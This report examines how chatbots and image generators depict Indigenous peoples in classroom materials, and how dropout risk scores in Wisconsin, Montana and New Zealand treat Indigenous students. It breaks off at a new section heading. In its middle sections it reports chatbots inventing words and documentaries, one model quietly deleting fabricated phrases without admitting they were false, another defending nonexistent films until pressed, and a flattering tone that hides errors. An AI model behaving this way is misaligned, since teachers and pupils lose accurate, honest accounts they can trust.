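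The models included Native Americans in their school stories as a subject, but almost never as pupils. A 100-word story can reasonably leave out everyone's ancestry, so the lack of Native American pupils would prove little if the stories never mentioned Native Americans at all.

*Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a 2026 review, cites an evaluation of practice cases about elderly patients in which Indigenous people rarely appeared. In May 2024, image generators asked for "an Australian mother" mostly produced white, blonde women, and no First Nations mothers unless the prompt specified one.

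### The stock characters

The word "Inuit" appeared 13 times in the stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, always for the weaker character, who was a patient in 12 cases. In one story by ChatGPT 4, an American doctor named James works by lantern light in a remote Alaskan village to save an elder with a heart condition. The elder has no name and never speaks, but thanks James with a smile. Although Alaska is part of the United States, the story ends with praise for James for looking past borders.

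Characters described as Native American had the stronger role 19 times and the weaker role 8 times. In 18 of those 19 cases, they were teaching someone an old-fashioned hobby. One of them, Dale, shows a friend from New York how to make dreamcatchers with "sacred feathers" and tells him stories of his ancestors.

The study's best-known result is that models cast some minority characters in the weaker role hundreds or thousands of times as often as in the stronger one. That comparison doesn't cover American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders, because it needs names with a strong racial association and the stories contained none for these peoples. The study therefore has evidence that the stories omit or stereotype them, but very little evidence about whether the stories subordinate them. The thirteen Inuit characters show the kind of portrayal the models default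 to, but they are too few to give a reliable rate.

*Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examines nationality in the same stories. Where one character had power over another, the weaker character had a non-American nationality 8,919 times and the stronger one did 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. More than half of the characters from one group of eight countries, including Guatemala, Peru and Kenya, were patients of an American doctor.

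To test whether the models simply favoured whichever nationality the prompt mentioned, Nguyen and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4.1 Nano, write 292,500 stories whose stronger character came from each of 195 countries in turn. Weaker characters from a different country almost disappeared, appearing in only 172 stories. But the settings still differed, with phrases such as "mango tree" and "bustling market" typical of stories about developing countries, and "final exam" and "coffee breaks" typical of stories about richer ones. One story set in Kabul described insurance as "a foreign concept to many".

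With the United States in the prompt, the newer model put a foreign character in the weaker role less than half as often as the older models did, although the paper argues that the change of model made little difference. The paper compares 1.4 per cent of the newer model's stories with 1.8 per cent of the older models' stories, but the second figure is a share of all 500,000 stories, and only half of those had a weaker role to fill. As a share of those 250,000, it is 3.6 per cent. The newer model's rate is based on 21 stories, and the wording had also changed from "American" to "from the United States", so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings from 2023 describe the models teachers use now.

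Newer models still produce stereotypes. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 stories written by 23 models in ten languages. Harmful associations varied with the language of the prompt, and tended to be about groups that already face prejudice where people speak that language. Translating a prompt out of English may therefore replace one set of stereotypes with another.

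Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a list of recognised countries leaves out Indigenous nations without a state. To learn how models portray a particular people, researchers need to ask the models about that people, as researchers in Australia and Hawaiʻi have done.

### Asking for a lesson

Alterator, Maddox and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot with gradually more complex prompts, to imitate teachers with different levels of knowledge. They describe the test in *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (2025). The underlying paper, *Re-authorising Colonialism or re-authorising Indigenous perspectives*, appeared in the *British Journal of Sociology of Education*.

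In *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation* (2026), McMaster, Morrison and two colleagues at the University of the Sunshine Coast and the University of Queensland told chatbots to answer as an Australian First Nations person. They then analysed their own reactions to the answers together, a method called collaborative autoethnography. The team had spoken about the subject at a conference in November 2024, in *First Nation academics' perspectives on misappropriating generative AI outputs*, so the models they tested were probably from that year or earlier.

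The Hawaiʻi study consisted of four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu in March 2025. All but one had used AI, 15 had used it in their teaching, and about 40 per cent had used it for something involving Hawaiian culture. The educators discussed text and images that ChatGPT and Gemini had produced that month, then designed tools for finding faults in such material. From the discussions, Zhao and colleagues identified five kinds of misrepresentation: false statements, shallow depictions, the dominance of Western accounts, a lack of diversity, and the treatment of Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past.

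Half of the educators said they had come across bias in AI output for teaching. Each workshop opened with a presentation that covered AI bias, which may have encouraged them to look for it. The study is a better guide to the kinds of fault that exist than to how common they are.

### Invented words and missing films

False statements were the most common concern among teachers in Hawaiʻi. One teacher used ChatGPT to organise the year's *moʻolelo*, the traditional stories that pupils must learn under the state's standards. The class had read about Māui and the finding of the islands, but ChatGPT described the story in which Māui captures the sun. Other teachers found Hawaiian phrases that no native speaker would put in a letter, or words without the *ʻokina*, the letter that marks a glottal stop. Such mistakes affect every subject in the Hawaiian immersion programme, because its teachers teach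 entirely in Hawaiian.

When Alterator and colleagues asked Copilot for a Welcome to Country, the reply included unrequested phrases presented as an Indigenous language, but the words do not exist. After the researchers objected, Copilot removed the phrases with no acknowledgement that they were false.

For a lesson on Indigenous Australians in the Second World War, ChatGPT listed documentaries, none of which existed. It had combined parts of real titles. When asked about the films, it gave detailed advice on how to find them, and it took persistent questioning to get an answer that they were not real. For the same lesson, one of the two models kept recommending a well-known book that was instead about the Stolen Generations, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children whom Australian authorities took from their families.

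Invented documentaries are probably the easiest of these faults to fix, because a chatbot that searches the web can check whether a film exists. Searching helps less with an Aboriginal language that has few pages online, because a word that doesn't appear there may still be real.

### Breaking protocol politely

A Welcome to Country is a ceremony that only an elder of the local people can perform, whereas anyone may give an Acknowledgement of Country, a short statement of respect for the people whose land it is. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for a Welcome, it called the request "wonderful" and "respectful", then gave instructions for an Acknowledgement while still calling it a Welcome. A teacher who followed them would have said roughly permissible words but wrongly presented them as a Welcome.

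Copilot explained the difference before adding the invented phrases. Alterator and colleagues object even to a correctly labelled template, because an Acknowledgement is supposed to be personal. That is a fair criticism of using templates, but people were reading out stock Acknowledgements long before chatbots existed.

The answers to McMaster and colleagues' request were superficial and merged many peoples into one, although Australia has hundreds of distinct First Nations. A better model might have named a nation and got its history right, but it would still have answered as a member of a people who had not given it permission. This problem of protocol is harder to solve, because greater accuracy would only have made the impersonation more convincing.

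### Pineapples and hula skirts

For a workshop example, the Hawaiʻi researchers asked a chatbot for a maths puzzle for fifth-grade pupils in Honolulu. It wrote one about three children, Malia, Leilani and Kai, picking pineapples. Evidently, the mention of Honolulu led it to use a fruit that visitors associate with Hawaiʻi. Pineapples remind many Hawaiians of the plantations and their part in the islands' colonisation. Teachers said that they kept seeing pineapples in AI output and that the fruit does not represent them. They suggested *kalo*, or taro, instead.

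The puzzle does not work as arithmetic either. If Kai picks k pineapples, then

k + 2k + (2k + 4) = 28

so 5k = 24, and Kai picks 4.8 pineapples.

Images had similar problems. One teacher reported that every picture of Hawaiʻi included people in hula skirts, whether or not the prompt mentioned them. In Australia, Murdoch University's *How AI is creating a new form of tech colonialism* describes an image that was supposed to show an elderly First Nations man but put him in a Papuan headdress. It suggests that the cause is training pictures whose labels do not record which people's clothing or art they show. A model can then learn what "Indigenous" pictures have in common without learning how one people differs from another.

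The teachers also complained that the AI pictures of a Hawaiian classroom showed only Polynesian children. One teacher estimated that about 30 per cent of pupils at one school are white. Shieh and colleagues found the reverse, but the two results are compatible, since prompts with the word "American" mostly produce characters with white people's names, while prompts with the word "Hawaiʻi" produce only Polynesian children. Neither result resembles an actual class, where a Native Hawaiian child may sit next to a white one and both may be learning Hawaiian.

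Teachers in one workshop also found the classroom dated and thought it belonged in the 1980s. When they asked for a picture of a *hukilau*, a way of fishing with nets, they first got a historical line drawing and had to reword the prompt to get something that looked like the present. The dreamcatchers and the lantern-lit clinic are examples of the same problem in generated text. A pupil who sees only such pictures could conclude that Hawaiians are a people of the past, even though each picture is hard to call false, since people did once fish and dress that way.

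### Whose account the lesson follows

Some of the lessons had mostly accurate content but treated Indigenous people as outsiders to the subject. For a physics class with Indigenous perspectives, ChatGPT suggested that pupils compare those perspectives with "scientific explanations of flight". The task presents Indigenous knowledge as separate from science and, as Alterator and colleagues point out, ignores Indigenous scientists. A teacher could instead have built a lesson around a returning boomerang, whose makers solved a problem in aerodynamics, and asked pupils to explain why it works.

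A plan for the wartime lesson had pupils write as an Indigenous person of the period and "emphasise empathy". Teachers set exercises like this on many subjects, and a well-informed teacher might make this one work. If the teacher lacks that knowledge, pupils have little to draw on but stereotypes, and any Indigenous children in the class have to listen to the results.

A teacher in Hawaiʻi said that chatbots told the islands' history from the perspective of the United States government, as if it had come to the rescue, and left out Queen Liliʻuokalani, whom American and European residents overthrew in 1893. Another said that AI had denied events the teachers knew had happened. Anyone can check a denial like that, but an account that leaves out the queen could pass a line-by-line fact-check, as ChatGPT's answer about Cook could.

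### Who was the author's teacher?

The most unusual request in the workshops was for a tool that shows the genealogy of a source. Beyond a citation, the teachers wanted to know who had written a statement, who that person's *kumu* (teacher) was, and who had taught the *kumu*.

Their reason was that Hawaiian stories and proverbs have no single correct version. People who learned them from different teachers interpret them differently, so there is often no standard text to check an answer against. Readers can instead check whether the author learned from someone with the standing to teach. "You're always going back to who was their teacher?" one participant said, adding that they would not trust a source without knowing this.

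A chatbot might offer two readings of a proverb, each with a link to a published page. One page's writer learned the reading from a respected elder, while the other page's writer made one up for a hotel brochure. An ordinary citation checker would pass both, because both citations are real and the readings differ only in where they came from.

Accepting only sources in Hawaiian does not help either. The teachers mentioned Hawaiian-language newspapers that printed disapproval of surfing or claims that *ʻohana*, the word for family, was made up. The content depended on who ran the paper.

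Australian educators can apply a similar test using YARNS or a guide from AIATSIS, the country's national institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies. Indigenous authors wrote or helped to write both, and teachers can use them to choose resources by checking who made them, whom they credit and how they represent people. Alterator and colleagues applied the two frameworks to the chatbots' output, which consistently failed because it did not credit sources properly or acknowledge the holders of the knowledge. According to La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history*, the study's main finding is that the tools separate Indigenous knowledge from its authors and custodians.

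That failure follows almost directly from how a language model learns. Training keeps no record of who wrote each sentence, so a chatbot that answers from its training alone cannot credit its sources. A chatbot could retrieve pages and name who wrote them, which would answer part of the objection. But the lineage of a teacher of *moʻolelo* is often not online, so someone from the community would have to supply it.

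Some teachers in the immersion programme did not want to share material with the whole internet. They already hesitated to post their own, for fear that people hostile to Hawaiians would distort it. The tool they asked for would therefore need a large collection of trusted sources and a way to keep outsiders from taking it, which raises the question of who controls the system.

The workshops produced two other designs. One was a small display showing which perspectives an answer includes and which it leaves out. Software can already estimate whether a text supports or opposes a claim, but a list of everything missing would be endless. In a practical version, the teacher would name a perspective and the software would check whether the answer includes it. This assumes the teacher knows which perspectives should be there. Zhao and colleagues also warn that such a display could present the suppression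 of Hawaiian history as one viewpoint among several.

The remaining design put a bright warning on doubtful passages and gave pupils a menu for choosing the type of bias they thought they had found. Teachers liked it partly because pupils would have to form their own view. Zhao and colleagues combined the ideas into a plan for a browser extension that works with several chatbots. Users would look up a source's lineage, report bad answers and read earlier reports, and someone with more cultural knowledge would review uncertain cases. The plan relies on a steady supply of these reviewers, and finding people to do the work unpaid may be harder than building the software.

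### Compared with what?

Human-made teaching materials have many of the same faults, so a teacher who gives up the chatbot may not avoid them. The Hawaiʻi teachers complained that standardised tests from the mainland mention snow days, attics and basements, which their pupils have never seen. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research that American schooling often presents Indigenous people as relics of the past.

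There is some evidence that models stereotype more than people do. *Marked Personas* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's descriptions of imaginary members of various groups with descriptions people wrote from the same prompts, and found more racial stereotypes in the models' versions. But these were character sketches by old models, and a school would want to know how a current chatbot's lesson compares with the one a teacher would otherwise use. Applying the YARNS and AIATSIS questions to the worksheets teachers already download would be a simple way to start. Many anonymous worksheets would presumably fail on attribution too.

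Alterator and colleagues think a simple web search would often have served teachers better than the chatbots. This is convincing for the documentaries, since a search would have found real ones, and good resources by Indigenous authors do exist. It is less clear that a search would be better for a teacher who doesn't know which results to trust.

The effect on pupils is also uncertain. Shieh and colleagues argue that stories like the ones they studied can do psychological harm, citing experiments on stereotype threat, in which reminding people of a stereotype about their group lowers their test scores. They show that the stories contain the kinds of cue used in those experiments, but they did not test the stories on readers. Psychologists also disagree about how large the effect is outside the laboratory. It is reasonable to expect a Native child who sees Native characters only as sick elders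 and dreamcatcher makers to be affected, but how much, and whether it changes the child's schooling, is unknown.

There was even less research on universities. *Indigenous Knowledges and Perspectives in the Age of GenAI* (November 2025) reported that a systematic search for peer-reviewed studies of generative AI and Indigenous communities in higher education found none. The researchers had to loosen their criteria to find any material to review.

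### The teachers who most need help

More than half of Australian teachers over 35 lack confidence in teaching Indigenous content, according to Alterator and colleagues. They fear doing the wrong thing and know little about protocol. The Conversation's *Generative AI in the classroom risks further threatening Indigenous inclusion in schools* infers that teachers who have to meet the requirements will turn to AI for help. The inference is natural, especially for those who did not grow up with the stories.

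A primary teacher in Alberta who has to connect the stars and seasons with First Nations ceremonies, but knows nobody in a Plains Cree community, might ask a chatbot for a Cree star story. The chatbot will supply one that reads well, but a teacher who needs its help probably can't judge whether the story is Cree at all, whether Cree storytellers would recognise this version, or whether protocol lets an outsider tell it in class at that time of year.

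The workshops in Hawaiʻi showed that whether teachers notice bias depends heavily on their background. Many teachers there have recently moved from the mainland. Some participants in one workshop saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle, and when the researchers showed them a faulty picture of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, they said they had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the same examples and predicted that new arrivals would use them "without thinking twice". Any of these teachers could have solved the puzzle and noticed that the answer was 4.8 pineapples, but the arithmetic would not have shown them what was wrong with using pineapples in the first place.

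This difference matters more than an average suggests. Suppose ten teachers know the culture well and ten do not, and each has ten lessons to prepare. The first group uses a chatbot for 20 per cent of its lessons and catches 90 per cent of the errors, while the second uses one for 80 per cent and catches 20 per cent. If half of all chatbot lessons contain an error, the numbers are as follows.

| | Lessons from a chatbot | With an error | Caught | Reach the class |
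|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten teachers who know the culture | 20 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Ten who do not | 80 | 40 | 8 | 32 |

In this invented example, the average teacher catches 55 per cent of errors, but only 17 of the 50 errors, or 34 per cent, are caught, because most reach the teachers least able to spot them. Nobody seems to have measured the real figures. The gap between the two percentages shrinks if teachers who know the culture use chatbots as much as other teachers do. Some in Hawaiʻi evidently do use them, since a teacher who knew the stories of Māui noticed that ChatGPT had mixed them up.

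The reassuring tone of the answers makes the errors harder to notice. A colleague with some knowledge might hesitate, or suggest asking an elder. ChatGPT called the request for a Welcome "wonderful", which reassures an anxious teacher that there is nothing to worry about. Several Hawaiʻi teachers who got poor answers wondered whether they had written the prompt badly. Others felt they had to check everything, which uses up the time the chatbot was supposed to save. The teachers worried more about their pupils, who tend to believe what they read and have less knowledge to check it against.

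Some Australian teachers avoid Indigenous content unless it is compulsory, so for their classes the alternative to a flawed chatbot-written lesson may be no lesson. A mediocre plan that gets such a teacher started could be worth having if its mistakes are small and a pupil or parent can correct them. A plan that includes an invented language is worse, because the class would learn it as real and the teacher would have no reason to correct it.

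## How do predictive systems judge Indigenous students?

Schools also use early warning systems, software that gives each student a risk score, usually for leaving school without a qualification, so that staff can offer help in time. Students and their families may not know that the score exists. Students in Wisconsin were surprised to hear of the state's system when reporters from The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, interviewed them in 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm*.

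### From school records to a warning

By 2014–15, 52 per cent of respondents to a federal survey of American public schools had some form of early warning system. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, 2023) trace the boom to two 2007 studies, in Chicago and Philadelphia, which found signs in students' attendance, behaviour and coursework that they might drop out.

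Montana's system shows the basic method. Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, describe a model with 24 variables, including the share of days attended, in-school suspensions, grades, credits and changes of school in the past year. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about a student into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

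Each x is a fact about the student, and each b is a weight the model learned from earlier students' outcomes. Suppose z is −3 for a student with no warning signs, which gives a dropout risk of 0.05. If poor attendance adds 1.5 to z, the risk rises to 0.18, and if failing grades add another 1, it rises to 0.38. Montana flags students as "at risk" above 0.15 and "extremely at risk" from 0.35, so this invented student would cross both thresholds. School staff then decide what to do. They might do nothing, provide extra help in a small group, or assign a mentor.

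A student just above the lower line still has an 85 per cent chance of not dropping out. Most students flagged just above that line will therefore be false alarms even when the model works perfectly, and principals told Clausen and colleagues that the "at risk" group contained many false alarms. But the records can't show which students these were. Clausen (2025) points out in *The tie of data to intervention* that a flagged student who graduates may have done so because the school stepped in.

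### What counts as absence, and as success

The definition of a warning sign can include cultural assumptions. In Wisconsin, students who missed up to 12 days of school in the previous year were rated low risk for attendance, those who missed 12.5 to 20 days moderate, and those who missed more high. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* specifies that absences count "for any reason". A student who was ill for nine days and spent four at ceremonies would therefore move from low to moderate, just as a truant would. This is a flaw in the rule, but nobody seems to have documented a case where ceremonies raised a Native student's risk score.

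The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction also described attendance, discipline, school moves and test results as "malleable", meaning that somebody could change them. Its *Early Warning Systems* gives the example of a high-risk student with low attendance, for whom the school finds a programme to improve attendance. This makes sense for a student who skips class, but less sense for one whose family keeps moving because of the rent.

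Definitions of success are easier to examine because agencies publish them. Wisconsin's score predicts graduation within four years, so a student who takes five counts the same as one who never graduates. New Zealand's Equity Index, a model that guides school funding, originally defined success as Level 2 of the NCEA, the national school certificate. In a 2019 briefing, the Ministry of Education (2024) explained that it had complete data on the certificate, which relates directly to schooling and is the minimum for many jobs and further study. It added that students who stopped at Level 1 earned less and were more likely to be unemployed.

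These are good reasons, and Māori parents have as much interest in their children's job prospects as anyone. But the measure leaves out other things a Māori school may exist to teach, such as the Māori language and a student's own ancestry, so the model would record no failure if a school taught them badly.

### Accurate sorting in Wisconsin

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Every year, the state trained new models on the five most recent groups of students whose outcomes it knew. The models used more than 40 facts, including race, sex, family income and test scores, to estimate a student's chance of graduating on time. The system labelled a student high-risk if the estimate was below 78.5 per cent even after adding a margin of error of about 3 points. About 11 per cent of students got this label.

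Perdomo and colleagues followed around 215,000 eighth-grade students and found that the system ranked them well. Nearly 97 per cent of the students it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group. A randomly chosen graduate had a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80 per cent of the time.

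The Markup was much more critical. It found that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student wouldn't graduate on time, and wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. Much of the overall error rate follows from the state's threshold. The state labelled students high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating on time was below 78.5 per cent, so a student could get the label and still be more likely than not to graduate on time. But staff may well have read the label as a prediction of failure, since few had any training. One superintendent recalled, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Schools in Racine once used the scores to choose students for a violence-prevention programme, though the model wasn't designed to predict violence.

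The racial differences are harder to interpret. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores understated all students' chances of graduating, but white students' by more. White students with scores of around 35 graduated 80 per cent of the time, as did other students with scores closer to 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached white students before classmates with the same real risk. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is consistent with The Markup's finding if the reporters counted false alarms as a share of all graduates, because a group with more low scores also has more graduates who were once labelled at risk.

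To test whether the label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just below the line with students just above it. The two groups were nearly identical apart from the label, so the label would probably explain any jump in graduation rates at the line. Students labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those labelled moderate-risk, which is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have done nothing. The estimate also suggests that most of the false alarms were probably not students whom the system had saved. If about 70 of 100 flagged students graduated and the label added 5, then 65 would have graduated anyway.

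None of these figures is specific to Native American students. Perdomo and colleagues group Native American students with Black, Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander and multiracial students as "non-White". Route Fifty's summary of The Markup's findings compares only Black and Hispanic students with white students, and includes no false-alarm rate for American Indian students.

Small numbers explain only part of this. If 1 student in 100 was Native American, the comparison of 1,888 students at the high-risk cutoff would include about 19 Native students, and any estimate of the label's effect on them would have a margin of error of nearly 70 points. But the full data would include about 2,150 Native students. If 11 per cent of them had a high-risk label, those roughly 237 students would be enough to measure the share of false alarms to within about 6 points. Researchers could therefore have checked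 whether the scores were accurate for Native students as a group, though not for the Menominee or the Ojibwe separately.

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether the state needed individual scores. Facts about a student's school and district predicted dropping out almost as well as individual records did, and five schools accounted for 10 per cent of all the state's dropouts. The department already knew that some districts were struggling, and in 2011 it had asked for $20 million in grants for them. The governor instead cut nearly $800 million from school funding, and the department turned to the warning system. A spokesperson later defended the scores as "math that reflects our systems", which may be true but is also a reason to spend the money on those systems.

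Targeting whole schools works in Wisconsin because the state is highly segregated. It might suit Native students at a reservation school, but it could miss those scattered among city schools with high graduation rates.

In September 2023, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) described civil rights groups' objections to the system. American law allows a public body to treat people differently by race only for a compelling purpose and with means that closely fit it. It is hard to argue that a label with no proven benefit meets this standard. On 12 October, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores and told districts that it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs.

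### Who got a score in Montana

Montana's model does not use race, family income or disability, and the state doesn't require schools to use it. In 2018–19, 62 districts used it and 333 did not. Clausen and colleagues compared the graduation records of students who started ninth grade between 2007 and 2017. After adjusting for sex, ethnicity and features of the school, they found that students with a score were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate than students without one at the same school. For Native students, the difference was 5 to 6 per cent.

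The Montana Office of Public Instruction's public summary of the research, *Montana Early Warning System*, presents the Native figure as part of the tool's impact on graduation. It omits that the study had too few Native students for the researchers to distinguish the Native result from the 3 points for everyone. The evidence therefore doesn't show that scores did more for Native students than for others, and selection could explain why there was a difference at all.

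Schools chose whom to score. Some uploaded records only for students they were already following, and those who arrived after the upload had no score. Students who change schools are less likely to graduate in general, so leaving them out makes the scored group look better. Suppose that scores have no effect, that 75 per cent of settled Native students graduate, and that 50 per cent of late arrivals do. If every scored student is settled and a fifth of the unscored ones are late arrivals, the graduation rates are

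scored: 75 per cent

unscored: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70 per cent.

The result is a gap of 5 points, about as large as the one in the study, from a tool that did nothing.

Selection can also hide a benefit. School staff told the researchers that they focused on the students who worried them most, who would be less likely to graduate than their classmates. Before adjustment, scored students were only 0.9 points more likely to graduate, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference rose to 3 points after adjustment, which suggests that scored students had started with poorer chances. It is unknown which of the two kinds of selection was stronger.

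Comparing whole schools avoids the problem of schools picking which students to score. When a school used the system at all, its students' chances of graduating rose by 0.4 points, again indistinguishable from zero. In schools that loaded data more than once a year, the rise was 0.8 points. If a score added 3 points and a school scored half of its students, the school's average should have risen by about 1.5 points, so it is doubtful that the scores themselves produced the 3 points. The study does not make this comparison for Native students.

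Even the whole-school figures may reflect something other than the scores. About a fifth of the schools where more than 10 per cent of students were Native used the system, and these schools also received federal money for disadvantaged students and qualified for one-to-one coaching from the state. Clausen and colleagues say their results cannot be read as causal and suggest an experiment with matched schools.

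It is also unclear how often anyone acted on the scores. In a 2022 survey, 39 per cent of the schools that used the system said they used no data when they intervened with students, though only 23 per cent of the people contacted replied. Staff at five schools that used the system heavily thought building relationships was central to preventing dropout. The researchers also interviewed staff at five schools with many Native students in reservation communities, but reported all the interviews together, so the study doesn't show whether those schools needed something different.

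### Predicting barriers in New Zealand

New Zealand's Equity Index gives each school a number, and nobody at the school sees a score for any student. This is close to what Perdomo and colleagues recommended for Wisconsin. In January 2023, the index replaced deciles, a system of ten bands based on five census measures of the areas where students lived. The index uses 37 variables about the students and their parents.

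The Ministry of Education's *How the Equity Index works* describes a three-step calculation. A model first uses data from 20 years of past students to estimate how their circumstances at different ages related to their achievement in NCEA Levels 1 and 2. It then identifies the same circumstances among the students enrolled at each school over the last three years. Finally, it averages the results into a number for the school between 344 and 569, where a higher number means greater barriers. This number determines which of 226 per-student rates of equity funding the school gets.

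Infometrics' *Will the Equity Index improve equity in school education* (2022) lists the index's variables, which include parents' income, education, benefits and contact with the justice system, as well as a child's contact with child protection services and changes of home and school. Like arrest records, some of these reflect how closely an agency watches a family as well as what the family is like.

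Ethnicity is also an input, although the ministry doesn't make this obvious. The version in the 2019 briefing used only socio-economic characteristics, and the ministry found some bias by ethnicity in the results. *The Schooling Equity Index*, from the Ministry of Education, sorts the current 37 variables into parents' circumstances, children's circumstances, national background and transience, without mentioning ethnicity. But the ministry's *School Equity Index Bands and Groups*, with figures from January 2026, warns analysts that comparing ethnic groups within a band could lead them to underestimate the importance of ethnicity, because the index already includes it.

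The warning implies that ethnicity affects the numbers, but the ministry does not state by how much. If having more Māori students raises a school's number, the school gets more money than it would based on family income alone. The model would also be treating Māori ethnicity as a barrier to achievement, much like a low income. Whether that is fair or insulting depends on whether the barrier lies in the student or in how schools treat the student, and the model's output doesn't show which.

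Although the index is more accurate than the old system, schools, including those that Māori communities run, can no longer have their number reviewed if they think it is wrong. The Ministry of Education's reasons, given in its *FAQs*, are that the index uses data about actual students, changes every year, and has too many variables to check with a survey of families, as schools could under the old system.

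*Assessing how schools are responding to the Equity Index* (Alansari, Turner-Adams and Li, 2023) draws on visits to 15 schools, all of them teaching in English. Principals generally thought the index was a step in the right direction, but were less sure that the money would improve results. Schools that were about to lose funding expected to cut social and cultural support roles first. These schools were overrepresented in the study, so it probably overstates how common such cuts would be.

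### The school with the highest pass rate

Te Kura Māori o Ngā Tapuwae is a Māori school in Māngere, South Auckland, with about 300 students from the first year of primary school to the last year of secondary. Most come from low-income homes. The school's index number is 492, about two-thirds of the way up the possible range. In 2023, it had the highest NCEA pass rate in the country.

*Te Kura Māori o Ngā Tapuwae* (Richards, Rei and Durie, 2025) draws on interviews with 28 students, relatives, graduates and staff. The school helped write the research questions, and Parehau Richards is a former student. The study is therefore a good source for how the school understands its success, but a weaker one for what caused it.

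The principal, Arihia Stirling, described a family of six living on $120,000 a year in a house meant for four, next door to people who each earn that much. High rents have pushed many families out of Māngere, so their children travel a long way through heavy traffic. The school has to run five buses to get students there on time, when three would be enough on clear roads. Stirling said public buses are no substitute, because students in the school's uniform face racism and even violence. Through the index, the school receives an extra $4 per student, or $1,200 in total, which goes towards transport.

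If a student misses the first lesson because of traffic, an early warning system records an attendance problem. A model could use that record to predict correctly that the student will struggle. Staff following Wisconsin's advice would then look for a programme to improve attendance, whereas the solution at Ngā Tapuwae was to add two buses.

The ministry could add rents and travel times to the index because they are measurable, but other barriers the school describes are harder to turn into variables. Many students have lost contact with their tribes, and Richards and colleagues report that families feel too Māori for South Auckland and not Māori enough for their tribal communities. The school credits its results to Māori culture and identity, leadership, love and shared effort, and 85 per cent of its staff are former students. It also raises its own money, including $60,000 in grants to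 send 40 students scuba diving, which is 50 times what the index brought in.

The pass rate calls for some caution. With 300 students in 14 year groups, each group has about 21, so one more pass or fail changes the rate by nearly 5 points. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the school reports good results since its foundation and other Māori schools of this kind also have high NCEA attainment. But parents who choose a Māori school may differ from those who don't, which could also affect the rate.

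The index estimates how hard students' circumstances make it to achieve, so Ngā Tapuwae's success doesn't prove it wrong. The school's staff would agree that those circumstances make it very hard, but they disagree with the ministry about what should follow. They use the term *mana motuhake*, or self-determination, for what the ministry calls equity, and they want the means to decide for themselves what their students need. A more accurate index might bring them more money, but the ministry would still decide what counts as a barrier and what counts as success. The school's leaders also don't want the ministry to turn their approach into a template for other Māori schools.

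### When income accounts for the gap

In 2024, the ministry analysed the records of more than 44,000 young people born in New Zealand in 2003. RNZ's *Māori students less likely to achieve University Entrance* (2024) gives the shares who left school without any NCEA qualification and the shares who left without University Entrance, the standard for starting a degree.

| Group | No NCEA qualification | No University Entrance |
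|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3% | 25% |
| European | 7% | 51% |
| Pacific | 10% | 70% |
| Māori | 18% | 78% |

When the ministry took socio-economic factors into account, the difference between Māori and European students in leaving without NCEA disappeared. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 25 per cent of poor students and 5 per cent of the rest leave without a qualification, whatever their ethnicity, and that 65 per cent of Māori students and 10 per cent of European students are poor. Then the shares are

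Māori: 0.65 × 25 + 0.35 × 5 = 18 per cent

European: 0.10 × 25 + 0.90 × 5 = 7 per cent.

These are the real figures, although the inputs are invented. The result is strong evidence against the idea that something about being Māori makes students fail at this level. It does not explain why so many more Māori families are poor. Richards and colleagues point to the confiscation of Māori land and to colonial schooling. Adjusting for income removes any part of the gap that these caused by making families poorer.

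The gap in University Entrance remained after the adjustment. The ministry estimated that Māori students were 1.36 times as likely as European students to leave school without it, but could not tell why from its data. It mentioned other evidence on discrimination, teachers' expectations and access to money. Mere Berryman, a professor of education at the University of Waikato, objected that the study had left out what happens inside schools. She asked how many Māori students schools had pushed out and how results varied among Māori. New Zealand reports Māori results separately far more often than American states report those of Native students, but a single Māori average still combines very different families.

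The ministry thought its findings could lead to an early warning system, though it told RNZ it was not building one and would not use the study to alter the Equity Index. Such a system would add little for University Entrance. RNZ's *The most likely reasons for failing University Entrance* (2024) reports that students with the strongest warning signs, such as a parent who had been in prison, had a 90 per cent chance of not achieving it. Among Māori students as a whole, the figure was already 78 per cent. When more than three-quarters of a group miss a standard, identifying the individuals most at risk is a poor guide to what needs to change. Leanne Webb, the principal of Aorere College in Auckland, said schools already knew which students were struggling, and worried that a list of likely failures would lead teachers to expect less of them.

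## Can statistical corrections make risk scores fair to Indigenous groups?

An analyst can adjust an unfair risk score at any stage, from the training records to the threshold at which staff act. Each adjustment depends on an assumption about the source of the unfairness, and these assumptions are often hard to check for Indigenous groups.

### What each correction assumes

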